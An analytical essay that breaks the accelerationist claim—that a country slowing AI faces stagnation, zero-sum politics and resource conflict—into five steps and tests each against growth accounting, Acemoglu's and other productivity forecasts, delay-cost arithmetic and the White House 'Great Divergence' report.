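# The argument that a country must speed up AI or face decline and conflict over resources

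## What the argument claims and who makes it

Accelerationism is the view that people should develop technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) above all, as fast as they can. Some accelerationists argue that a country that slows AI gives up its main way of getting richer. Its economy then stagnates, they say, while its rivals pull ahead. Its citizens start to fight over shares of an income that no longer grows, and eventually the country runs short of resources and falls into conflict, either internally or with its neighbours. They therefore consider speed the cautious choice, and they reject the cost of data centres, chips and power stations as an objection because they expect the resulting growth to cover it.

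Investors, company heads and officials in Washington and Beijing have used parts of this argument to oppose limits on AI or to support spending on it. The main economic objection comes from critics who accept that technology matters but argue that rushing it leaves a country with more capacity than it can profitably use, floods markets with subsidised money and cheap output, and may never earn back what it cost.

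### The five steps

The argument is easier to judge as the five separate claims below, because each depends on an assumption that the others do not establish.

1. Growth depends on the speed of AI. For this to hold, AI must raise output across the whole economy, and the pace of work at the frontier (the most capable systems at a given time, and the work of building them) must set the pace of the gain. If hospitals and building firms need ten years to absorb a new tool, inventing it a year later may cost far less than a year's growth.
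2. A slow country declines. The gains from AI must stay largely with the countries that build it. A country that can rent a foreign model cheaply, or download one, has lost less than the argument supposes.
3. Decline makes life zero-sum. People must respond to weak growth by treating each other's gains as their own losses, and courts, elections and welfare systems must fail to contain the quarrel.
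4. Scarcity leads to conflict. Shortage itself must drive people to fight, even where trade, substitution or doing without would have been cheaper. AI must also relieve more scarcity than it causes, given the electricity and materials it consumes.
5. Acceleration pays for itself. The returns must exceed the full cost of the build-out, arrive before the debts fall due, and reach whoever paid, or at least someone whom the government can tax.

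The first four claims build on one another, so all four together are less likely to be true than any one alone. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the full path from slow AI to conflict about a 41 percent chance. The claim that acceleration pays for itself is about cost, and it can be false even if the problem is real, because a country may badly need growth and still waste money on the wrong way of getting it. Other reasons for wanting AI soon, such as new medicines, don't depend on a prediction of national collapse.

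### What the economic terms mean

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the value of the goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. Total output matters for a country's international influence, and output per person for its people's living standards. A country with a shrinking population can produce less in total while its average resident grows richer.

Economists trace growth to its sources with a simple accounting rule:

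growth of output ≈ growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Capital means assets such as machines, buildings and software, and α is the share of national income that goes to their owners, roughly a third in many rich economies. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy obtains from a given amount of labour and capital. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they infer its growth from the output growth that capital and labour do not explain. Suppose output grows by 2.3 percent in a year when capital grows by 3 percent and labour by 0.5 percent. Capital accounts for 1 percentage point and labour for about 0.3, and economists attribute the remaining point to TFP growth. This is the usual measure of technical progress, but because it is a remainder, it also includes the effects of better management, changes in regulation and measurement errors.

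A country declines absolutely when it becomes poorer, and relatively when it grows more slowly than its rivals. If two economies start at equal size and one grows at 1 percent a year while the other grows at 3 percent, the slower one will be 28 percent larger after 25 years, but its share of their combined output will have fallen from 50 to 38 percent. Its households will be better off, but its diplomatic and military influence may well have shrunk.

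A situation is zero-sum when one party can gain only what another loses. Shares and rankings are always zero-sum, but incomes are not, since everybody's can rise together. The argument can mislead here because relative decline is a fall in share or rank, so anyone who starts from it can call the situation zero-sum even if nobody has become poorer or more hostile.

The reply about forced speed uses the terms overcapacity, dumping and "capital dumping". Overcapacity means that firms can produce more than they can sell at prices that cover their full costs. It can last for years, because the owner of a finished plant loses less by running it than by closing it, as long as the price covers wages, power and materials. In trade law, dumping means exporting at a price below the home price or below cost, so an efficient producer that sells cheaply everywhere and covers its costs is not dumping. "Capital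 dumping" is not a standard economic term, but a loose label for investing heavily in capacity with little regard to return, often with state support. Such spending can produce overcapacity, and overcapacity can lead firms to dump abroad, but each can occur without the others.

### From the physics of civilisation to "grow or die"

The Silicon Valley form of accelerationism began in May 2022, when a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) in a social media post, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes later identified the user as Guillaume Verdon, co-founder of the company Extropic, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

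Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published that July, which hardly mentions countries. They start from thermodynamics, arguing that matter under a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy, and that life is one result. Intelligence, in their account, speeds up this process by finding useful patterns. They see firms and states as larger organisms of the same kind, competing for resources, and argue that capitalism steers resources towards whichever of them serve civilisation best. They conclude that people should help the process along, and that holding civilisation in a static equilibrium would be "a recipe for catastrophic failure".

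Even if the physics is correct, it implies little about policy. People can't work out what to want from a tendency of matter, or use it to compare a country that grows at 1 percent with one that grows at 3. Slowing one technology is also very different from freezing a civilisation. The notes' second argument is closer to ordinary economics. It holds that systems adapt faster when many different things are tried at once, so central control makes a society less adaptable by suppressing variety. Verdon's allies use this argument against regulators, but it applies equally to a government that pushes a whole economy's savings into one kind of data centre.

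Verdon has since summarized the message as "accelerate or die, and those are our choices", in an interview for the podcast *The Last Invention*. Marc Andreessen (2023) supplied the economic case behind that slogan, an argument about growth, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. He was open about his connection to the movement. 404 Media pointed out at the time that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and that his manifesto linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders.

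He writes that societies, like sharks, must "grow or die", and that growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth forever, because populations in developed societies are shrinking and the use of natural resources has sharp limits, "both real and political". He adds that technology may always have been the only cause of growth, since it made larger populations and the use of natural resources possible.

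An argument by elimination needs a complete list, and this one leaves out capital. The accounting rule includes it, and countries have grown fast for decades largely by building factories, roads and houses. Over the very long run the omission matters little, because each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before, and capital alone cannot keep output per person rising. But it matters a good deal over ten or twenty years, which is the horizon of any decision about AI. The AI build-out is itself an accumulation of capital, so growth during the construction of data centres does not prove that the technology inside them has made anyone more productive. The point about population also has a gap. Fewer workers mean slower growth in total output, which affects a country's rank, but not necessarily slower growth in output per person.

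The manifesto extends its argument about technology to AI by calling intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress" and AI a universal problem solver. In *Marc Andreessen*, a January 2026 interview for Lenny's Newsletter, Andreessen said that American productivity has grown about half as fast in his lifetime as it did between 1940 and 1970, and about a third as fast as it did between 1870 and 1940. He added that populations are about to fall too, so "we actually need AI to work in order to get productivity growth up".

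That is a reason to want AI to work, but it does not settle how fast frontier AI has to advance, and his own account of the slowdown weakens the case for speed. In a conversation with Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he divided the economy into sectors where "innovation has been allowed to happen", such as consumer electronics, and much larger ones where it has not, such as health care, education and housing. According to the summary of his June 2026 discussion with Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional rather than technological (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026, *Beyond P(doom)*). If he is right, advancing frontier AI faster or somewhat slower will make little difference to hospitals and housing until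 the rules change.

Andreessen's manifesto explains how stagnation leads to ruin in one sentence, which says that not growing leads to "zero-sum thinking, internal fighting, degradation, collapse, and ultimately death". He supports this with a line from the economist Paul Collier, that lack of growth is a "kill-all", but does not give an example of a society that declined this way, estimate how long the decline takes, or discuss what might stop it. He mentions internal fighting but not war between states over resources, which is the last step in the popular version of the argument.

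Resources fit poorly into his argument. In the manifesto, he rules out natural resources as a source of growth because they are sharply limited, but a few pages later he describes nuclear fission as "virtually unlimited" clean energy. In January 2025 he told the Hoover Institution that the United States has "apparently unlimited natural resources". He could answer that technology lifts the limits, and he more or less says so in the manifesto. But a country with such plentiful resources has less reason than most to fear a conflict over scarcity.

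In a separate passage of the manifesto, Andreessen argues that economic, cultural and military strength all flow from technological strength, and that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". This is relative decline, whereas the sentence about collapse concerns societies that do not grow at all. A country that slows AI and still grows at 1.5 percent a year might fall behind its rivals without coming close to collapse. Andreessen conflated the two again in the Hoover interview, where he said that Britain, Germany and Canada had stopped growing and were probably shrinking. Germany's economy did contract in 2023 and 2024, but British and Canadian output kept rising slowly, although Canadian output per person fell.

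In his manifesto, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of the value it produces, and the rest goes to society. He takes this as proof that innovation is a form of philanthropy. The finding also means that builders can lose money on a technology that greatly benefits the world. If most of the benefit goes to users, a country may do well by using AI effectively without building much of it, which weakens the claim that slow countries decline.

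Falling prices, the manifesto's measure of abundance, can also result from overcapacity. Lower prices can last if a better method has made a product cheaper to produce, but not if owners are selling below full cost to keep their plants running, because somebody is losing money and will eventually stop. Andreessen trusts markets to sort this out, and warns that without market discipline "there is no limit to how crazy things can get". He therefore cannot consistently defend a build-out that governments force or subsidise.

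Critics object to different parts of the argument. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, shares the manifesto's hope of abundance but objects to its list of enemies, which includes risk management, sustainability and tech ethics. Meyer sees these as ways of choosing a route to progress that need not block it. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, reject the premise that wealthy countries need growth. They belong to the post-growth school, which opposes growth as a goal in wealthy countries because it damages the environment and adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met. They note that growth in these countries has been slowing for years, and argue for redesigning economies so that people can live well without it. If such a redesign is possible,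 stagnation is dangerous only for societies whose institutions depend on growth. No wealthy country has deliberately tried this for long, so the argument gives more reason to doubt that collapse is inevitable than to believe that a safe alternative exists.

### Who holds which part

Andreessen comes closest to making the whole argument. He states the first three steps, gives a domestic version of the fourth and assumes the fifth. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) notes that by June 2026 he also had a seat on PCAST, the council of outside experts that advises the White House on science and technology.

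Others emphasise particular steps in the argument. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, argues for the middle step, that a society without growth turns zero-sum. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, argues that the United States will go bankrupt under its public debt unless AI and robots raise its output, a claim about both growth and acceleration paying for itself. The Trump administration concentrates on national decline, and a White House report describes what AI might do as a "Great Divergence", the historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Some Chinese policy advisers also focus on decline, arguing that falling behind in AI is a greater danger to China than moving too fast, though they give the state a directing role that Andreessen would call central planning.

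The complete argument therefore combines claims from different people, and hardly anyone defends all of it. Someone persuaded by Thiel on stagnant societies would still need a separate reason to believe Musk on the debt.

### One country or all of humanity

The composite also combines a claim about humanity with a claim about individual countries. Verdon's notes are about civilisation and the manifesto is mostly about societies in general, while officials in Washington and Beijing worry about their own country. If one mid-sized country slowed AI alone, humanity would lose almost nothing, but that country might fall well behind others. If all countries slowed by the same amount, none would fall behind another, but humanity would forgo whatever growth AI would have brought in the meantime. The claim about humanity depends on the overall pace of progress, while the claim about a country depends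 largely on the gap between it and others, and on how easily it can use what they invent.

The most careful argument for speed at the level of humanity is about extinction rather than national decline. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and the economist Philip Trammell modelled how faster technological progress affects the risk of human extinction. Their paper concludes that it usually lowers the risk in the long run, as Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* explains. One reason is that faster progress can shorten a dangerous stage of technology. If that stage carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 18 percent over 20 years and about 5 percent over 5 years. The other reason is that richer societies can afford to spend more on safety.

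The arithmetic works for dangers that accumulate over time. When the danger comes from the step itself, such as switching on a system that its makers cannot control, taking that step sooner does not reduce the danger and leaves less time to prepare. *Faster, please!* contrasts this paper with one by the economist Chad Jones. He finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about pushing AI forward for economic gain alone, although the prospect of longer lives would justify more danger.

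Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* shows why the two claims need separate evidence. He argues that the first country to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could gain a decisive military and economic advantage, which is a reason for the United States to stay ahead. He also warns that racing through the transition because of international competition creates extreme risks, so a country that speeds up because it seems prudent may endanger everyone, including itself.

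People who all want the technology also disagree about whose interest is at stake. In September 2026, heads of AI companies proposed slowing frontier AI development so that safety work could catch up, a policy they call pacing. Rao (2026) backed it in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as the quicker route in the end. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports pacing but rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes the passage where Amodei argues this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

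## How much growth a country loses if AI comes more slowly

The argument's first step, that growth depends on the speed of AI, starts from sound economics. Because a rich country already has plenty of equipment, most of its lasting growth comes from total factor productivity (TFP). The White House Council of Economic Advisers reaches the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). A rise in TFP also makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital. In the textbook model, where a third of income goes to capital, a 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises output by about 1.5 percent.

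Accelerationists look to AI for growth because workers and new ideas are getting harder to find. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects the US population to grow by only 0.3 percent a year over the next decade, half the rate it had forecast a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). The population is also ageing, and CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the share of people aged 16 and over who work or look for work will fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036.

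Research has become more expensive too. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by treating technical progress as a product of two things:

growth of TFP = research effort × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s but growth had not sped up, so each researcher was adding far less than before. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The paper estimates that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate.

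In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Chad Jones, who also advises caution where AI could be catastrophic, examines what this trend would mean if the population shrank. In his model, a shrinking population eventually produces too few new ideas to keep raising living standards, so they level off while the population dwindles.

AI that does office work more cheaply lets the existing workforce produce more, but firms get that gain only once. AI that does research could add to the supply of ideas every year, however few people there are. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish innovations that raise productivity growth only while people are still adopting them from those whose effect lasts much longer. The second group includes general purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further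 inventions, and inventions that make research more productive. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think AI has all the marks of a general purpose technology, according to their Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. If they are right, AI could raise growth for decades, though we still wouldn't know by how much.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, worked out the best-known low estimate, which he first circulated in 2024. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, relied on Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small savings into a national total. If a task accounts for 2 percent of the economy's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2 percent more with the same resources. For AI as a whole, that gives:

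rise in TFP = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could do about 20 percent of the tasks in the economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. In the experiments he used, AI cut the labour cost of a task by about 27 percent. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of such tasks, so the overall saving was 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. After including the investment that would follow, he expected GDP to be 0.9 to 1.6 percent higher after a decade.

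He thought even this might be too high, because the experiments had covered tasks that are easy to learn and check, and he cut the TFP figure to less than 0.55 percent. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), warned readers not to mistake the result for a yearly gain. The gain in an early version of the paper was 0.71 percent over the whole decade, but Cowen would have found 0.71 percentage points every year plausible.

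Getting from one figure to the other does not require extreme assumptions. The table below starts from Acemoglu's inputs and makes one further change in each row.

| Inputs | Tasks affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI can do 40% of work, up from 20% | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Firms also automate 60% of that work, up from 23% | 24% | 14.4% | 3.5% |
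| The saving on each task also doubles | 24% | 28.8% | 6.9% |

The last result is more than ten times the first because the changes multiply. It comes to about 0.7 points a year, roughly Cowen's figure. In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also estimated about 0.7 points a year in their middle case. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that they used the same formula as Acemoglu but got a different result because they used different inputs.

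Several of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date because AI has progressed since 2024. His figure for the work that AI could do relies on researchers' 2023 ratings of each task against the language models of the time. His cost savings come from trials of early writing and customer-service assistants, which answered requests one at a time, whereas current agents carry out long pieces of work on their own. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated where a camera system would be cheaper than workers doing the same visual tasks. The price of running a model of a given quality has fallen steeply since then, so firms can now profitably automate tasks that would have failed that cost comparison.

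The first input was open to dispute even in 2024. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) used the same ratings for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, and concluded that AI could affect 40 percent of the economy. Most of the difference arises because Arnon counted tasks that AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of, which Acemoglu left out.

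Better language models have done less to expand what AI can do in manual work than in office work. Arnon estimates that AI could automate about 76 percent of tasks in office support but only 9 percent in construction. Even with a capable model, a hospital still has to reorganize its staff, records and rules before it saves money.

Even with larger inputs, the formula covers only savings on tasks that people already do. It misses new products and any acceleration of research, and Arnon lists both as limitations of his own version. By accelerating research, AI could address the problem that Bloom and his colleagues found, and a low result from this method is not evidence that it will fail to do so. The formula is also unreliable for very large changes. If AI made half of all tasks almost free, the other half would soon account for nearly all costs, and making the first half even cheaper would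 hardly matter.

### Forecasts from 1 percent to explosive growth

The CBO added an AI effect to its baseline for the first time in February 2026. It assumed that AI would raise yearly productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points through 2036, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). Arnon's forecast is a little higher. He assumes that firms will adopt AI about as they adopted personal computers and cloud services, which 40 to 50 percent of workers were using after a decade. On that assumption, the boost to yearly growth peaks at 0.2 points in 2032 and fades as firms run out of profitable uses. A lasting boost of just under 0.04 points remains, because the industries that use AI most were already growing faster than the rest and come to make up more of the economy.

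Goldman Sachs expects AI to automate about a quarter of labour tasks in advanced economies, first measurably affect American GDP in 2027, and add 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth by 2034. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, the bank's economists had said that AI could add 1.5 points a year, as its chief economist Jan Hatzius recalled in Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Perspectives on Macroeconomic Shifts* (2026). Much of the gap between the two figures is due to timing, because the larger one described the ten years after adoption became widespread and did not specify when that would be.

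Iñaki Aldasoro and co-authors, in a 2024 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, got far higher estimates by assuming that AI makes every sector at least somewhat more productive. In 2001, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already considered machines that can do everything people do. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less than the last because there are too few people to work with them. Hanson's machines can build and run more machines, so this shortage disappears. If machines produce half their value in output each year, their owners reinvest 40 percent of that output, and a tenth of the machines wear out, then the stock of machines and total output both grow by 10 percent a year for as long as materials and energy last. Hanson gets much faster growth by assuming that computers also become cheaper. He also found that wages could eventually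 fall along with the price of computers, so people who depend on wages could become poorer while output grew very quickly.

| Forecast | Assumption that matters most | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years | US GDP 0.9–1.6% higher after ten years |
| CBO, February 2026 | AI adds 0.1 points a year to productivity growth | US GDP 1% higher by 2036 |
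| Arnon, September 2025 | AI can affect 40% of GDP; labour savings rise from 25% to 40% | US GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075 |
| Goldman Sachs, first published in 2023 | AI automates about 25% of tasks | US growth 0.4 points a year higher by 2034 |
| Aldasoro and co-authors, 2024 | Every sector gains something | US GDP 20–45% higher after ten years |
| Hanson, 2001 | Machines do all human tasks | Growth of about 45% every year |

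For comparison, the Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate that the whole information technology revolution raised American GDP by about 14 percent. The lowest forecasts for AI, by Acemoglu and Arnon, cover how much it will raise productivity once people use it, not how much building it adds to GDP. AI investment therefore does not rule them out, although the council argues that it seems to. The council says this investment alone raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in early 2025.

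Averaging these forecasts would make little sense, because Hanson describes a different kind of economy from the one in the CBO's baseline. The White House report mentions his result but treats human-level AI as outside its scope. Anyone who uses Hanson's growth rates to argue for speeding up AI therefore has to show that machines will soon do all human work, including manual work, and the other forecasts in the table don't support that.

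### What showed up in the figures by late 2026

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year in the previous business cycle. This improvement only brings growth back to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2 percent. Growth has not clearly accelerated as AI has spread. *The silent wager* (Bales, 2026), a study for the German development bank KfW, puts it at 2.3 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025. Productivity rose at an unusually high annualised rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly growth varies too much for a single quarter to establish a trend.

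Economists disagree about what caused the recovery in productivity. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that AI has had a small effect so far and that the recovery probably has causes older than generative AI. One such cause, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, is that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound, and output per worker rose when they later let the extra workers go. Jason Furman, a former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI may have contributed about 0.5 percentage points of the roughly 14 percent rise in productivity since 2019, as 冯 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*.

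The same article has a gloomier calculation by Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD. He found that TFP did not drive productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and was falling in 2026. Output per hour can rise while TFP falls, because workers also produce more when they have more equipment. If capital per hour grows by 4 percent, and a third of income goes to capital, that alone raises output per hour by 1.3 percent. A boom in data centres could well have this effect. But Mihov was speaking in July, before the strong third quarter, and TFP figures for a single year are rough.

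AI's effect on productivity is clearer in the industries closest to it. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity growth at information companies has been well above its earlier rate since generative AI arrived, and has far outpaced growth in the wider economy. Goldman Sachs (2025) found that technology, research, engineering and consulting had contributed far more to recent productivity growth than other sectors, and thought AI was probably part of the reason in the tech industry. The national effect is still modest. If a sector produces 5 percent of output and its productivity growth rises by 6 percentage points, national productivity growth rises by 0.3 points.

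Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under 0.5 percent a year.

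These answers seem at odds with the trials of programmers that Arnon collected. In one trial, programmers with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, and in another they worked 56 percent faster. But writing code is only part of producing software. If it takes up 40 percent of a project, doing it three times as fast shortens the whole project by about 27 percent, and by less if reviewers have more code to check. The economy gains only when people use the result, so activity can rise much more than finished output. Light use of AI also explains some of the gap. The executives in the survey who used AI themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week. If that were typical of all staff, and AI saved a quarter of the time on that work, the gain would be about 1 percent of a 40-hour week.

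Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive for now, because they pay people to experiment with AI and have gained little from it. Most have not adopted it on any scale. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. He expects the others to follow. He predicts that yearly productivity growth will rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, well short of the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

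Earlier technologies took a long time to raise productivity. According to Bales, productivity growth in American factories stayed below 1 percent a year for two decades after electric power became marketable in about 1890. It passed 5 percent in the 1920s, after factories had switched to assembly lines and a separate motor for each machine. Bales also says AI may spread faster because offices are already digital. Given this history, AI's weak results so far are poor evidence that the eventual gain will be small. But they do count against the idea that growth in 2026 already depends on how quickly laboratories release better models.

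### What a two-year delay costs

Suppose that an economy would grow by g percent a year without AI, and that AI adds b percentage points. If the gains arrive T years late, the economy grows at the lower rate for T years and at the higher rate from then on. It never makes up the lost ground, but it does not fall further behind either:

output with the delay ÷ output without it = e^(−bT/100)

For small numbers, this means that output ends up about T × b percent lower than it would have been.

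With b = 0.3, close to what the Goldman Sachs forecast implies, a two-year delay leaves output 0.6 percent lower. The federal revenue and its share of GDP in CBO (2026) imply an American economy of about $32 trillion, so the loss would be roughly $190 billion a year at today's size. If the economy would have grown by 1.7 percent a year without AI, it would reach any given level of output less than four months late. With b = 3, which is within the range of Aldasoro and his co-authors, output ends up 5.8 percent lower, a loss of almost $1.9 trillion a year, and the economy reaches a given level of output about 15 months late. A two-year delay can't put a country more than two years behind where it would have been, however large b is.

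The calculation assumes that AI raises growth by the same amount for ever. If that amount varies, a delay of T years lowers output at any date by whatever AI would have added over the previous T years without the delay. In Arnon's forecast, AI never adds more than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, so a two-year delay would lower GDP by at most 0.4 percent, in the early 2030s, and by less than 0.1 percent in the long run. If AI's contribution to annual growth rose by half a percentage point every year, because AI was speeding up its own improvement or the rest of science, a two-year delay would leave output about 9 percent lower after ten years, and the gap would still be widening. The case for urgency is therefore much stronger if AI transforms research than if it mainly makes office work cheaper.

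A permanent slowdown is worse than a delay because the loss keeps growing. If a country's rules permanently cut AI's contribution to growth from 0.3 to 0.2 percentage points a year, the loss would pass 0.6 percent after six years and reach about 2 percent after twenty. So whether a proposal to slow AI has an end date matters as much as how strict it is.

All these figures depend on how many years late the gains arrive, and slowing work at the frontier for two years might delay them by much less than that. New models affect national output only as they spread through the economy, and most firms are still learning to use the models they have. Furman told Yicai that people use only a small part of what existing models can do, and that he would be optimistic about productivity even if the models stopped improving. If half of AI's gains over the next few years will come from wider use of existing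 models, a two-year pause at the frontier would lower GDP by 0.3 percent when b is 0.3, about half the loss given by the formula. Rules that stopped hospitals or banks from using existing models could reduce GDP by more than the pause would.

Research may be an exception, since scientists who work on hard problems can use a better model almost at once. If AI's largest gains come from new discoveries, how quickly the best models improve matters more than surveys of ordinary firms suggest. How much growth a country would lose to delay depends mostly on how much of AI's effect on growth will come from such discoveries, which nobody has yet measured.

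### Slower gains and a shrinking economy

None of these delays would make a country poorer than it is now. CBO forecasts that American output will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, including 0.1 points from AI. Without AI, the rate would be about 1.7 percent, and the economy would be about 18 percent larger after ten years instead of 20 percent. The Trump administration expects growth of 3.0 percent, according to AEI. A country that planned for 3.0 percent and got 1.7 would still grow, but it would have less money than planned.

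Absolute decline needs another cause, such as a war, a financial collapse or a workforce that shrinks faster than productivity rises. Of these, only the shrinking workforce is part of the accelerationists' argument about population. A country's workforce and population might both shrink by 1 percent a year while its capital stays constant and its TFP grows by 0.5 percent. With labour's share of income at two thirds, total output would fall by about 0.2 percent a year, but output per person would rise by about 0.8 percent. If the population shrank by only 0.5 percent a year, as it might in an ageing country, output per person would still rise by about 0.3 percent. An extra 0.3 points of annual growth from AI would turn the fall in total output into a slight rise.

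## Whether falling behind in AI means national decline

Most forecasts imply that a country that slows AI would keep growing, in which case it could decline only relative to its rivals. The White House Council of Economic Advisers raised this worry in January 2026, when it asked whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence. It concluded that AI could significantly raise the GDP of "countries that embrace it".

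### Who is ahead, and at what

The council compares countries on investment, performance and adoption, and ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. American private investment in AI came to $109 billion in 2024, against $9 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out state spending, which the council puts at about $56 billion for 2025. The United States has a much larger lead in building AI than in using it.

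| Measure | American share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Venture funding for generative AI start-ups | about 75% |
| AI computing capacity, May 2025 | about 74% |
| Large AI systems, 2024 | 47% |
| ChatGPT traffic, November 2025 | 19% |

The computing figure comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and ChatGPT traffic data exclude most Chinese users, who have their own chatbots. Still, the pattern is plausible. Israel and Singapore use Anthropic's Claude more per person than the United States does, and middle-income countries accounted for half of all generative AI use in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because many people there lack electricity. Rich countries tend to adopt AI sooner, so poverty may slow adoption as well as result from slow adoption.

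Europe is the council's example of decline. The EU produced 27 percent of world output in 1980 and 14 percent in 2025, measured at purchasing power parity, which allows for differences in prices between countries. But world output grew by roughly 3.3 percent a year and became about 4.3 times as large, so the EU's output still grew to about 2.2 times its 1980 level. The EU's population grew by only about a tenth, so its output per person roughly doubled.

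The American share fell too, from about 21 percent to about 15 percent on the same measure, even though American companies led the world in computers and the internet. China, India and other poorer countries were growing faster. The council itself describes the past 25 years as a "great convergence". Europe's economy was over a quarter larger than that of the United States in 1980 and is now slightly smaller. Most of that change reflects population, which grew by about half in the United States. Nearly all of Europe's loss of share came before generative AI.

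The council comes closest to linking AI with national growth when it discusses Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. Growth in the member countries averaged 2.5 percent a year between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.1 percent in the G7 countries. The council finds this "not surprising", given the members' forward-looking view of technology.

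The comparison cannot show that AI caused the difference in growth. The Pax Silica partnership dates from December 2025, after the period compared, and the United States and Japan belong to both groups. The G7 average must have given Italy the same weight as the United States, because the American economy produces about half of the group's output and grew by well over 2 percent a year. Factors other than AI also affected growth. Some Pax Silica members are small economies with fast-growing populations, and Germany, a G7 member, lost its cheap Russian gas.

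AI's known effects on productivity are also too small to explain the gap. A difference of 1.4 points a year adds up to nearly 4 percent over the period, whereas Jason Furman credited AI with about half a percentage point of American productivity growth since 2019. Some members profited from selling chips or building data centres, but those gains came from supplying an investment boom rather than from using AI. A better test would take countries with similar incomes and growth before 2022 and check whether growth then accelerated in those that adopted AI faster.

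### What caused the first divergence

The council takes its title from *The Great Divergence* (2000), by the historian Kenneth Pomeranz. The book gives little support to the idea that Europe pulled ahead because it embraced technology and Asia did not. Pomeranz compared England with the Yangtze delta, the richest part of China, and argued that as late as 1750 they had similar living standards and similarly developed markets. Both were also running short of land, which then had to supply food, fuel, fibre and timber.

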